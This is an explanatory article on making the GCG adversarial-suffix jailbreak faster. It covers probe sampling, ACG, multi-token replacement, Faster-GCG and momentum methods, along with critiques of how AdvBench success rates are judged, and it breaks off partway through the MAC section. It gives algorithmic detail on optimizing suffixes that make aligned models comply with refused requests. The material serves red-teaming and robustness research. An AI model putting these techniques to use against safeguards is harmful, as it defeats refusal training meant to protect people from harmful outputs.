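# Making GCG jailbreak search faster: probe sampling, ACG and related methods

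## How GCG searches for a suffix and why it is slow

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an algorithm for jailbreaking language models, which means getting them to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a string of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts) to the unchanged request. It then changes this string, called the adversarial suffix, one token at a time to make the model more likely to comply. GCG is a white-box attack, which means it requires the weights of the target model, the model under attack. Researchers therefore use it mostly on open-weight models, although Zou and colleagues found that suffixes from small open models also worked on some commercial chatbots of the time.

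In 2024 several groups published ways to speed up this search, aiming for the same attack success with less computation. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a small model to discard most of the options before running the target model on the rest. The company Haize Labs changed the search procedure itself in its Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG). Speed matters because attacks of this kind typically take more than 100,000 model calls, which is too many for large quantitative studies or for adversarial training, where developers attack a model during training to teach it to resist (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024, *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*). GCG is still the usual starting point for such work, and *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents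 write new attack algorithms, counts more than 30 methods descended from it.

### The loss

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. From these probabilities GCG computes a single number, the loss, which measures how far the model is from complying:

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the request, s is the adversarial suffix, and y is a chosen opening of a compliant reply, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The term p(y | x, s) is the probability that the model's reply begins with y when the input is x followed by s. A lower loss is better for the attacker.

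The probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token of y. If a model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, the opening has a probability of about 0.35 and the loss is about 1.05. At 0.5 per token, the loss is 6.9. One forward pass (a single run of the model over x, s and y together) gives all the terms, so the searcher can score a suffix without generating a reply.

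The loss covers only the opening of the response. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that has begun to agree will probably go on to provide the content. They decided against using only the first word as the target, because a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Restating the request in y reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, and a model can still open with the right words and then write nothing useful.

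### One step of the search

The suffix has a fixed length, 20 tokens in the original experiments. Testing every possible change to it is out of the question. Falcon 7B, one of the models that Geisler and colleagues attacked, has about 65,000 possible tokens at each position, which makes 1.3 million ways to change just one token of the suffix. GCG narrows these down as follows:

1. Run the target model forward on the request, the suffix and the target opening, then run a backward pass, which gives the gradient of the loss at every suffix position.
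2. At each position, shortlist the k replacement tokens with the most negative gradient. Zou and colleagues set k to 256.
3. Make B candidates. Each candidate is a copy of the current suffix in which one randomly chosen position gets a random token from its shortlist. The standard B is 512.
4. Run the target model forward on all B candidates to get their actual losses.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

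With these settings, the shortlists hold 5,120 possible changes, and GCG tests about a tenth of them in each iteration. The current suffix is not among the candidates in step 5, so the loss can go up from one iteration to the next.

GCG tests 512 candidates after computing a gradient because the gradient only estimates how each replacement would change the loss. A token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient g gives the slope of the loss for very small changes to the entries of that list. GCG treats this slope as constant over the whole replacement, so it estimates the effect of replacing token a with token v as g_v − g_a. Since g_a is the same for every v, ranking the tokens by g_v alone gives the same order.

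A real swap, however, moves the 1 from one place in the list to another in a single jump, and the loss may not change linearly between the two. Suppose the loss along the line from the old token (t = 0) to the new one (t = 1) is 2 − t + 3t². The slope at the old token is −1, so the linear estimate is that the swap will lower the loss from 2 to 1. In fact, the swap raises it to 4. The gradient can therefore help pick out replacements worth testing, but only a forward pass shows whether any of them lowers the loss.

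HotFlip, from 2017, made the swap with the best gradient. AutoPrompt, from 2020, used forward passes to test several replacements, but only at one position chosen in advance at each step. GCG spreads its tests over all the positions. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt at the same number of forward evaluations per step, on a task where the model had to output an exact harmful string. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 3% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 88% and 57% for GCG. The choice of candidates can evidently make a large difference without more forward evaluations per step, which is one reason to expect that GCG's own search can be improved.

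### What a run costs

A full run in the original experiments has 500 steps and evaluates 512 candidates at each step. A single request therefore takes 256,000 candidate evaluations but only 500 gradient computations.

Scoring candidates takes almost all of the computation in a GCG step. *Claudini* uses the approximation that a model with N parameters needs 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass. Computing the gradient therefore takes 6N FLOPs per token, and scoring 512 candidates takes 1,024N, or 99.4% of the step's total. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a variant of GCG that replaces the backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient but scores candidates the same way. With B at 512, this change would save less than 1% of a step's computation.

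Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 9.2 seconds per GCG step for Llama-2-7B-Chat on one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. At that rate, a full run of 500 steps takes about 77 minutes, and a test of 100 requests would occupy the GPU for more than five days. Vicuna-7B took 4.8 seconds per step, or 40 minutes for a full run. The Llama-2 run requires about 202 trillion FLOPs per step, or about 10¹⁷ in total.

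These times depend on the setup. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports 24 A100-hours for running GCG separately on 100 prompts against a Llama model, or about 14 minutes per prompt. Run length and implementation quality affect the time as much as the GPU does, so the difference between 77 and 14 minutes doesn't measure progress.

The cost of a run is roughly T × B × c, where T is the number of steps, B the number of candidates per step and c the cost of scoring one candidate. This leaves four places to save:

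- Cheaper scoring lowers c, for example by letting a much smaller model do part of the work.
- Fewer candidates means a smaller B.
- Fewer steps means a smaller T, which requires each step to make more progress.
- Earlier stopping ends the run when the suffix works, whatever the limit on T.

Stopping early can greatly shorten the search on weakly defended models. In a test by Geisler and colleagues on Vicuna 1.3 7B, GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second and had succeeded on 83% of requests after one minute, or about 18 steps. Most of a 500-step run would therefore be wasted. But stopping early requires generating and judging replies during the search, and mistaking a failed attempt for a success ends the search too soon.

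The ways of saving time also interfere with one another. A step that tests fewer candidates will usually find a worse one, so the search may need more steps.

### What "speedup" can mean

A speedup is the old cost divided by the new cost, and studies of GCG measure cost in four ways.

- Time per step is the number of seconds that one round of the search takes. It is easy to measure, and it is the figure that Zhao and colleagues report, but it leaves out how many rounds the search needs.
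- Time to success is the number of seconds until the suffix works. This is closest to what a tester pays for. It depends on the hardware and on the definition of success, and a run that never succeeds has no time to success at all. An average over successful runs alone can make a method look fast because it fails on the hard requests.
- Candidate evaluations are a simple count that does not depend on the hardware. The count treats a pass through a small model and a pass through a large one as equal, unless the researchers list them separately.
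- FLOPs take model size into account. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for them on the ground that the choice of GPU, low-level code and batching can change running time by orders of magnitude while the attack stays the same. FLOPs also put gradient steps and calls to helper models on one scale. They do not show how well a method keeps a real GPU busy.

A variant of GCG with faster steps can still take longer to succeed. Suppose that GCG tests 500 candidates per step, takes 10 seconds a step, and needs 100 steps for some request. A variant that tests 100 candidates per step takes 2 seconds a step, but it makes poorer choices and needs 600 steps. The variant succeeds after 1,200 seconds, while GCG succeeds after 1,000. The variant also evaluates more candidates in total, 60,000 compared with GCG's 50,000.

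GBDA, an older attack, optimizes continuous mixtures of tokens by ordinary gradient descent and does not score batches of candidates. In the same one-minute test on Vicuna, it ran at 29.3 steps per second, almost a hundred times GCG's rate, but succeeded on only 40% of requests, compared with 83% for GCG.

### AdvBench and the refusal-phrase judge

Most of these experiments use AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the model must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions, for which any reply that attempts to carry out the instruction counts as a success. Researchers rarely run the whole set. Zhao and colleagues used the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviors, as the original paper did for its single-request attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026)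 used 50 behaviors that earlier researchers had picked to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack works. For the behaviors, a person or a program has to judge whether it worked. Zou and colleagues asked whether the model had made a reasonable attempt at the task and allowed for human judgment. Many later studies instead count a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". Zhao and colleagues used this rule, though they acknowledged that it is imperfect. It remains popular because it is free and always gives the same result for the same reply. The list of phrases can differ between studies, however. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which applies the rule to some 215,000 replies, uses a list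 of 30 phrases, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses 18.

A reply can contain no refusal phrase and still not answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of Vicuna's replies to requests that an attack had translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The attack's success rate on Vicuna was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, but 6% when a language model graded the replies for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness. Checking for refusal phrases can also cause the opposite error. The usual lists include "As an" to catch "As an AI", so a helpful reply containing "As an example" would count as a refusal if the rule ignores context.

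GCG's own scores fall under stricter judging. In the same study, it scored 34% on Llama 2, 90% on Vicuna and 74% on Qwen3 when replies were checked for refusal phrases, but 18%, 34% and 28% when the grading model judged them. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides independent support for the stricter one. Mu tested a judge with the same grading criteria but a different underlying model, and found that it agreed with human labels on 89.5% of replies in one collection and 93.0% in another.

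Published success rates for plain GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat vary accordingly. One comes from *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026), which used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

| Study | AdvBench behaviors | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | first 100 | reasonable attempt, with human judgment | 56% |
| Zhao and colleagues | first 100 | refusal phrases | 69% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 at random | GPT-4 | 40% |
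| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 without near-duplicates | refusal phrases | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | the same 50 | grading model | 18% |

Differences in the judge do not explain all of the variation in GCG scores. Nguyen and colleagues ran only 250 steps, which may be why their refusal-phrase score is half that of Zhao and colleagues. But the 56% and 69% scores differ by 13 points even though both come from the same 100 behaviors and the same number of steps. A method that beats another laboratory's GCG score by a dozen points may therefore not have a better search.

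## Probe sampling: using a small model to discard candidates

Probe sampling reduces the computation needed to score candidates. Zhao and colleagues kept GCG's gradient computation and its 512 candidates per step, but first scored all the candidates with a much smaller language model, called the draft model. The target model then scored only a few dozen. In the main experiments, the draft model was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The target models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, are more than fifty times as large.

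GPT-2 only has to rank the candidates in roughly the order of the target model's losses, so that the good ones come near the top. It doesn't have to predict the losses themselves.

### The algorithm

One step of probe sampling works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient on the target model and make B candidates, as in GCG.
2. Score all B candidates with the draft model. In parallel, score k of them, chosen at random, with the target model. These k candidates are the probe set.
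3. Rank the probe set by each model's losses and compare the two rankings. The result is the agreement score α, where 1 means that the rankings are identical.
4. Keep the (1 − α)B/R candidates with the lowest draft-model losses, and always at least one. These are the filtered set. R is a constant that controls how many candidates the filter removes.
5. Score the filtered set with the target model.
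6. Take the candidate with the lowest target-model loss as the new suffix, whether it comes from the filtered set or the probe set.

The target model checks fewer candidates when the two models agree more closely. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement again at every step. They reasoned that, because all the candidates in a batch differ from the same suffix by one token, agreement on a sample should hold for the rest of the batch but might not hold for the next suffix.

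With k set to 32, R set to 8 and GPT-2 as the draft model, α averaged 0.45. The filtered set then has (1 − 0.45) × 512 / 8, or about 35, candidates. The target model scores these and the 32 candidates in the probe set, about 67 per step instead of 512.

The idea comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up ordinary text generation. A draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the target model checks them all in a single pass. A rule for accepting and rejecting the predictions ensures that the final text follows exactly the same probabilities as text generated by the target model alone. Probe sampling has no such guarantee. It can miss the best candidate because the target model never scores most of those that the draft model ranks low. Zhao and colleagues could not use speculative decoding itself because it relies on tokens following one another in a text, whereas GCG compares separate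 alternatives.

### Why a step is only 3.5 times faster

With probe sampling, the target model scores 7.6 times fewer candidates, but a step on Llama-2 is only 3.5 times faster, taking 2.6 seconds instead of GCG's 9.2. One reason is that each step still includes running the small model and computing the gradient. Going by parameter counts, 512 passes through GPT-2 take about as much computation as nine through Llama-2, and the gradient takes as much as three. The total is equivalent to 79 target evaluations, compared with 515 for GCG, which would cut FLOPs by a factor of 6.5. The measured reduction was a factor of 5.0, from 202.3 to 40.7 trillion FLOPs per step.

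Time fell by less than FLOPs because much of each step takes equally long however few candidates pass the filter. When Zhao and colleagues raised R to 64 in tests on a separate validation set, only about four candidates passed the filter, but a step still took 2.0 seconds. GCG took 9.16 seconds on the same requests, so stricter filtering could not have raised the speedup much above 4.6. A smaller probe set also offers little benefit, since the target model scores it while the draft model is still working through the full batch. Halving the probe set to 16 candidates saved 0.03 seconds. Cutting it to eight saved half a second, but the success rate dropped from 85% to 64%.

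### Two versions of the agreement score

Zhao and colleagues describe α as Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a candidate's ranks in the two lists. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

The paper's formula for α has a 3 where Spearman's ρ has a 6, so α equals (1 + ρ)/2 and stays between 0 and 1, the range given in the text. The text describes a score of 0 as "non-agreement", but with this formula unrelated rankings score 0.5 and only reversed ones score 0. The code in the paper's appendix uses ρ itself.

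When α is 0.45, the filtered set has about 35 candidates under either definition of α, but the score means different things. If α is ρ, the GPT-2 and Llama-2 rankings agree moderately well, and the candidates GPT-2 ranks highest are better than average. If α is (1 + ρ)/2, then ρ is −0.10, and GPT-2's ranking is slightly worse than a random one.

The code's version is more plausible. Zhao and colleagues also tried Sheared-LLaMA, a smaller model made by removing parts of Llama 2, as the draft model, and its average score was 0.35. Under the printed formula, ρ would be −0.30, so Sheared-LLaMA would tend to rank candidates in the opposite order from Llama 2.

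The search could work tolerably even if the draft model's ranking were useless. If the target model scored 67 candidates picked at random from the 512, the best would on average rank seventh or eighth in the whole batch. A good success rate is therefore weak evidence that the draft model ranks candidates well.

### Results on AdvBench

The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 100 AdvBench behaviors, judged by refusal phrases.

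| Method | ASR | Time per step | FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 9.2 s | 202.3 trillion |
| GCG with simulated annealing | 68% | 2.7 s | 50.6 trillion |
| Probe sampling | 81% | 2.6 s | 40.7 trillion |
| Probe sampling with simulated annealing | 74% | 1.6 s | 32.3 trillion |

In simulated annealing, the search sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less and less often as the run goes on. This can let it escape a suffix that no single change improves. Accepting worse candidates does not itself reduce the compute per step, so the fourfold drop in FLOPs implies that the annealed runs also did much less scoring per step.

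The 5.6-fold speedup in the paper's abstract is for probe sampling and annealing together. Probe sampling alone gives a 3.5-fold speedup, and annealing alone, which uses no draft model, gives 3.4. A run of 500 steps would take about 77 minutes with neither method, 22 with probe sampling and 13 with both. None of these figures measures how long an attack takes to succeed.

GraySwanAI's *nanoGCG*, a separate implementation of GCG, ran up to 2.9 times as fast with probe sampling in its developers' tests. The developers compare this with the paper's speedup of 5.6, but that figure includes annealing, which is not among *nanoGCG*'s listed options. The paper's speedup without annealing, 3.5, is the fairer comparison.

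The speedup was smaller on Vicuna, where probe sampling cut the time per step from 4.8 to 2.3 seconds (2.1-fold) and adding annealing cut it to 1.5 seconds. GCG already succeeded on 99% of the behaviors and both faster versions on 100%, so the Vicuna results are weak evidence about whether the shortcut harms the attack. On AdvBench's harmful strings, probe sampling raised success from 57% to 69% on Llama-2 and from 88% to 91% on Vicuna, with speedups of 4.1-fold and 2.4-fold.

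Probe sampling with GPT-2 as the draft model needed no more memory than GCG, and the target model took up most of that memory. Draft models with more than a billion parameters required a second A100 GPU.

Zhao and colleagues also tried suffixes from Llama-2 on other models, but their comparison of transfer mixes two sets of requests. The 69% success rate they report for GCG on Llama-2 itself matches the test set result, while the rates for probe sampling with three different draft models (85%, 91% and 57%) match the validation set results. Any difference in transfer could partly reflect the choice of requests.

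The same filter works for other searches that generate many prompts and score each one:

- AutoPrompt ran 1.8 times faster on two language-classification tasks, with RoBERTa-base as the draft model for the larger RoBERTa-large. Accuracy slipped from 91.4% to 90.6% on one task and from 69.3% to 68.9% on the other.
- APE, which searches for good instructions for ordinary tasks, ran 1.8 to 3.0 times faster on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.
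- AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves readable jailbreak prompts, ran 2.3 times faster in one version and 2.5 times faster in another. Its success rate on Llama-2 went from 56.2% to 55.9% in the first and from 60.8% to 62.1% in the second.

### Does probe sampling raise the success rate?

Probe sampling raised success on Llama-2 by 12 points, even though letting a weaker model discard candidates should make each step slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter adds helpful randomness. GCG always takes the best candidate it has tested, which can leave it stuck, and an occasional second-best choice might get it moving again. They compare this to training a neural network on small random batches of data, where the noise often helps.

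With only 100 requests, chance could account for much of the gain. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 69% and 81% is about 0 to 24 points. The equal gain on harmful strings makes chance alone a less likely explanation, and pooling the two tests narrows the interval to 3 to 21 points. For the faster version with annealing, the gain on behaviors is 5 points, with an interval of −7 to 17, so a small loss is still possible.

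The main evidence for randomness comes from tests with different values of R. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on the validation set, 100 requests drawn at random from the 400 AdvBench instances outside the test set. GCG succeeded on 66% of these requests.

| R | Average filtered set, at α = 0.45 | ASR (validation) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 60% | 2.01 s |
| 16 | 18 | 70% | 2.31 s |
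| 8 | 35 | 85% | 2.60 s |
| 4 | 70 | 81% | 3.02 s |
| 2 | 141 | 76% | 3.41 s |
| 1 | 282 | 79% | 5.19 s |

The probe sampling paper attributes the peak at R = 8 to the right amount of randomness, with too much above it and too little below. A simpler explanation for the low score at R = 64 is that the target model evaluates too few promising candidates. Between R = 1 and R = 8, the scores differ by at most nine points, which could be chance with 100 requests. Picking the best of several settings on one set of requests also tends to overstate how well that setting works. Probe sampling led GCG by 19 points on the validation set and 12 on the test set.

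A test of the probe set's size is harder to reconcile with the randomness explanation. In one run, Zhao and colleagues made the probe set as large as the whole batch. With this setting, the target model scores all 512 candidates and the search takes the best, just as GCG does, so the draft model has no influence on the choice. A step took 9.58 seconds, slightly longer than in GCG, as expected. But the success rate was 87%, compared with 66% for GCG on the same requests.

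The filter had no effect in the run that gained 21 points, so its randomness cannot explain the gain. A gap that large is also unlikely to be chance, so the GCG baseline probably differed from the probe sampling runs in some other way. If so, the 87% run is the better baseline for the validation tests. Compared with that run, probe sampling at its standard settings has a success rate two points lower, a difference well within chance, and takes a little over a quarter of the time. Probe sampling also saves a lot of time with AutoPrompt and AutoDAN, and changes their success rates by about one point in either direction.

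A stricter judge might also change the gaps between Zhao and colleagues' methods, because they checked only for refusal phrases. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) added randomness to GCG directly, by sampling both the replacement tokens and the next suffix instead of always taking the best. On Llama-3.2-1B, the better of two settings raised success on AdvBench from 68.7% to 73.6% when they checked for refusal phrases, but made no clear difference when GPT-4o judged the replies. Even that 4.9-point gain is smaller than the 5.1-point standard deviation they reported for plain GCG over ten random seeds.

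### Does the agreement score help?

Probe sampling is most distinctive in adjusting the filter at every step, but there is little evidence that this helps. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the score α at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, success on the validation set was 70%, 77%, 75% and 81%, compared with 85% for the adaptive score. The fairest comparison is with fixed scores of 0.6 and 0.3, which kept 26 and 45 candidates, on either side of the adaptive average of 35. The adaptive score did better by 8 and 10 points, but with only 100 requests, differences of that size cannot be reliably distinguished from chance.

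With GPT-2, α had a standard deviation of 0.11, from which Zhao and colleagues conclude that agreement varies significantly between batches. But a score based on 32 candidates would vary about that much even if the true agreement never changed. For two unrelated rankings of 32 items, the standard deviation of ρ is 1/√31, or 0.18, and that of (1 + ρ)/2 is 0.09.

They also replaced Spearman's correlation, which gave a success rate of 85%, with other measures. Kendall's tau gave 74% and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma gave 79%. These two measures are identical when no two candidates have the same loss, so the five-point difference between them is probably mostly noise. Spearman's lead over gamma is only slightly larger, at six points.

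The comparison of draft models raises a more serious problem. These figures also come from the validation set, with Llama-2 as the target.

| Draft model | Parameters | Average α | ASR (validation) | Time per step | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 91% | 3.93 s | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.45 | 85% | 2.60 s | 1 |
| BART | 406 million | 0.46 | 76% | 2.93 s | 1 |
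| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.51 | 81% | 2.82 s | 1 |
| Phi | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 82% | 4.83 s | 2 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 72% | 3.38 s | 2 |
| Flan-T5 | 248 million | 0.61 | 57% | 3.89 s | 1 |

Across these seven models, the correlation between average α and success rate is about −0.86, which is evidence against treating α as a measure of how far to trust a draft model. Sheared-LLaMA had the lowest average α and the highest success rate, while Flan-T5 had the highest average α and the lowest success rate, 57%. That is below GCG's 66%, although the paper's text says that even the weaker draft models beat that baseline.

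This is partly due to the formula, which lets fewer candidates through when α is high. At their average scores, Flan-T5 passes about 25 candidates to the target model and Sheared-LLaMA about 42. But GPT-2 with α fixed at 0.6 passed 26 and still succeeded on 77% of requests, so the size of the filtered set does not explain Flan-T5's result.

Zhao and colleagues say Flan-T5 failed because it is very different from Llama 2, and Sheared-LLaMA succeeded because it is derived from Llama 2. That is a reasonable guess, but α should detect similarity to the target model, and it was higher for Flan-T5 than for Sheared-LLaMA. Because a higher α makes the search discard more candidates, the search can discard the most when the draft model is least suitable.

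Users therefore have to choose a draft model by trial and error, and time per step does not include this extra work. For this reason, *Claudini* left probe sampling out when tuning the settings of 25 older attacks. With its standard settings, probe sampling still reached a slightly lower average loss than GCG for the same FLOPs.

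## ACG and other changes to the search procedure

ACG and several related methods change GCG's search on the target model so that it needs fewer candidates, fewer steps or both, and they do not use a draft model.

### ACG and the 38-fold claim

Haize Labs published ACG on 28 March 2024 in a blog post titled "Making a SOTA Adversarial Attack on LLMs 38x Faster". GraySwanAI credits the post for *nanoGCG*'s options to change tokens at several positions in each candidate and to keep a buffer of good earlier suffixes. ACG also uses schedules, which change settings during the run. The AI agents in *Claudini* borrowed these schedules for one of their first attacks.

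The 38-fold figure means little without its baseline, and the title includes no target model, hardware, test set or measure of success. A 38-fold speedup would cut the 77-minute run on Llama-2 to two minutes, but a ratio of that size can arise in different ways. Suppose a search tests 64 candidates per step instead of 512, which cuts FLOPs per step by a factor of 7.7. If it also stops after 100 steps while GCG always runs for 500, total FLOPs fall 38-fold. A factor of five would come from stopping early, which GCG could also do.

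Better code can also produce a speedup without changing the search. *nanoGCG*, for example, stores the model's intermediate results for the tokens before the suffix, which are the same for every candidate. If 60 tokens come before a 20-token suffix and a 20-token target opening, the model processes 40 tokens per candidate instead of 100. The search finds the same suffix with less than half the computation. A new method with this feature would look much faster than a version of GCG without it.

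In *Claudini*, ACG ended with a higher average loss than GCG in the main comparison, which gave both methods equal compute. ACG also did worse in a test on a single harmful request, though one request is weak evidence. One agent combined ACG with a technique that rescales gradients inside the model and reached a loss of 5.31, while GCG with the same rescaling reached 4.56 in the better of two settings.

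### Changing several tokens at once

A candidate with four changed tokens takes no longer to score than a candidate with one. If all four changes help, the search can make them in one step instead of four. The risk is that one of the changes makes the candidate worse, or that changes which help separately make it worse together.

A simple model shows why the best number of changes should fall during a run. Suppose the effects of random replacements on the loss follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and add up when several replacements are made at once. The lowest of 512 draws from a bell curve is usually about three standard deviations below the average.

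- Early in the run, the suffix is poor, and the average replacement might raise the loss by only 0.5. The best one-token candidate then lowers the loss by about 2.5, and the best four-token candidate lowers it by about 4.1.
- Late in the run, most replacements do damage, and the average one might raise the loss by 2.5. The best one-token candidate still lowers the loss by about 0.5, but the best four-token candidate raises it by about 3.9.

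Even in the early phase, changing four times as many tokens brings only 1.6 times as much progress. The shortlists that give 5,120 one-token changes also give about 12 million two-token changes, and 512 candidates cover almost none of those.

The method in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) determines at each step how many tokens to replace. One way is to score the usual one-token candidates first, then combine the best change with the second best, the third best and so on, and score these combinations too. Scoring ten combinations would add only 2% to the computation needed to score 512 candidates, and the search could still use a single change whenever the combinations do worse.

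Jia and colleagues report success rates near 100%, but their full method also changes the target opening and the suffix from which the search starts. The starting suffix alone can make a large difference. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) compared ways of starting GCG against a model defended against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is given to work on. GCG succeeded in 6% of cases when restarted from random strings and in 16% when started from a suffix that had already worked on another example. A version that started from suffixes found for earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) reached 88%, though an attacker would rarely have access to those checkpoints.

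*Claudini* tested the multi-token part of Jia and colleagues' method without the new openings and starting suffixes. This part alone reached a somewhat lower average loss than GCG for the same compute, so replacing several tokens at once seems to help, but much less than one might expect from the full method's near-perfect success rate.

MAGIC, another multi-token method, uses g_a, the gradient's entry for the current token, which GCG does not use. This entry differs between positions, so it can help choose which positions to change, though it doesn't affect the ranking of replacements at any one position. A high value suggests that the current token is raising the loss, while a low value suggests that the token is worth keeping. GCG picks positions at random, so many of its candidates replace tokens that already work well.

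*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAGIC is up to 1.5 times as fast as GCG, with equal or higher success rates. The abstract does not specify whether the speedup is in time per step or time to success. MAGIC succeeded on 74% of requests with Llama-2, but that number is hard to interpret without a GCG baseline from the same experiments, because the published GCG success rates that *Sockpuppetting* lists for Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%.

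### Buffers, smaller batches and early stopping

GCG always continues from the newest suffix, even when the loss has just gone up. A buffer stores the best suffixes found so far, so the search can return to one of them after a bad step. This is especially useful when the search changes many tokens at once, because a bad step can undo a lot of progress.

However, a buffer can keep the search at the same suffix. If the search returns to that suffix whenever no candidate beats it, each step draws 512 candidates at random from the same 5,120 possible changes. After ten steps, it has tried about 63% of them, and after 46 steps about 99%. If none of them lowers the loss, the search is stuck. Without a buffer, GCG would have moved to a slightly worse suffix and might have found an improvement from there. In the prompt-injection tests, GCG with a buffer succeeded in only 2% of cases, fewer than GCG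 with random restarts.

Testing fewer candidates saves the most compute per step. In the bell-curve example, the best of 64 candidates is about 2.3 standard deviations below the average, compared with 3.0 for the best of 512. Early in the run, the smaller batch lowers the loss by 1.8 per step instead of 2.5, using about an eighth of the compute. Late in the run, the best of 512 still lowers the loss by 0.5, while the best of 64 raises it by 0.2. A small batch can therefore make quick progress at first and then stall. A buffer would keep the loss from rising, but the search would still need many attempts to find the next improvement.

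Smaller batches also need less memory, but a search can save memory without testing fewer candidates. *nanoGCG* has separate settings for the number of candidates per step and the number that the GPU processes at a time. Scoring 512 candidates in eight groups of 64 gives the same losses as scoring them all together. When a paper reports that a method uses less memory, the saving may come only from changing the second setting.

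*nanoGCG* can stop early when the model's most probable token matches the target opening at every position. The forward pass that scores a candidate already provides this information, so the test adds almost no computation. If a candidate passes, a model that always outputs its most probable token will produce the opening exactly.

This test can give a different result from a loss threshold. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability just above 0.5, the test passes even though the loss is almost 6.9. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.95 but the tenth has 0.4 and another token is more likely in its place, the test fails even though the loss is only 1.4.

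The test can stop the search on a failed suffix, because a model can produce the target opening and then refuse. It can also let the search continue needlessly when a model complies in different words. A search that stops for lack of progress may stop too early. The version of GCG in *Sockpuppetting* stops when it finds no better candidate for a number of steps, and the paper gives this as a possible reason for GCG's low success rates in its experiments.

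### Choosing better candidates

*Faster-GCG* (2024) changes how the search uses the gradient. GCG's linear estimate becomes less reliable as the distance d between the embeddings of the current token and its replacement grows. An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a token. The slope of the loss contributes a change proportional to d, while the curvature contributes one proportional to d². GCG ignores the curvature, so it tends to overrate distant tokens whose estimates look good.

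*Faster-GCG* therefore adds a distance penalty to the gradient estimate. Suppose one replacement is at distance 1 with an estimated loss change of −1.0, and another is at distance 3 with an estimated change of −1.8. GCG ranks the distant one higher. If curvature adds 0.5d² to the loss, the nearby replacement lowers the loss by 0.5 and the distant one raises it by 2.7. A penalty of 0.5 per unit of distance changes the estimates to −0.5 and −0.3, which puts the nearby replacement first. The penalty requires no extra runs of the target model, but if it is too strong, the search will miss distant tokens that would have helped.

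The second change is to the sampling. GCG is equally likely to test any of the 256 tokens on a shortlist. The revised version of *Faster-GCG* controls the sampling with a temperature, which sets how strongly the search favors the tokens with the best estimates. At a low temperature, the search tests almost only the top-ranked tokens, which makes good use of a small batch if the estimates are accurate.

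Favoring the top-ranked tokens makes the search more likely to loop. It might replace one token, then change it back because the gradient now favors the old one. In GCG, any particular change on the shortlists has only about a 10% chance of being in the next batch, which usually breaks such a loop. A search that always tests the same top-ranked changes lacks this randomness, so *Faster-GCG* skips suffixes that it has already tried.

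The revised *Faster-GCG* paper reports 32,000 candidate evaluations per request instead of GCG's 256,000, a sevenfold reduction in running time, and an average success rate of 78.1% on five models. Running time fell slightly less than the eightfold drop in evaluations, as expected if the search still computes a gradient at every step. For example, 500 steps of 64 candidates each would reduce evaluations by a factor of 8 and FLOPs by a factor of 7.7. However, *Faster-GCG* did far worse than GCG in *Claudini*'s comparison at equal compute, so its advantage may depend on the task or the implementation.

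*Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) introduced MAC, which improves the shortlists by using gradients from earlier steps. GCG computes a new gradient at each step and discards the old one. MAC keeps a running average instead. Such averages usually take this form:

m_t = μm_{t−1} + (1 − μ)g_t

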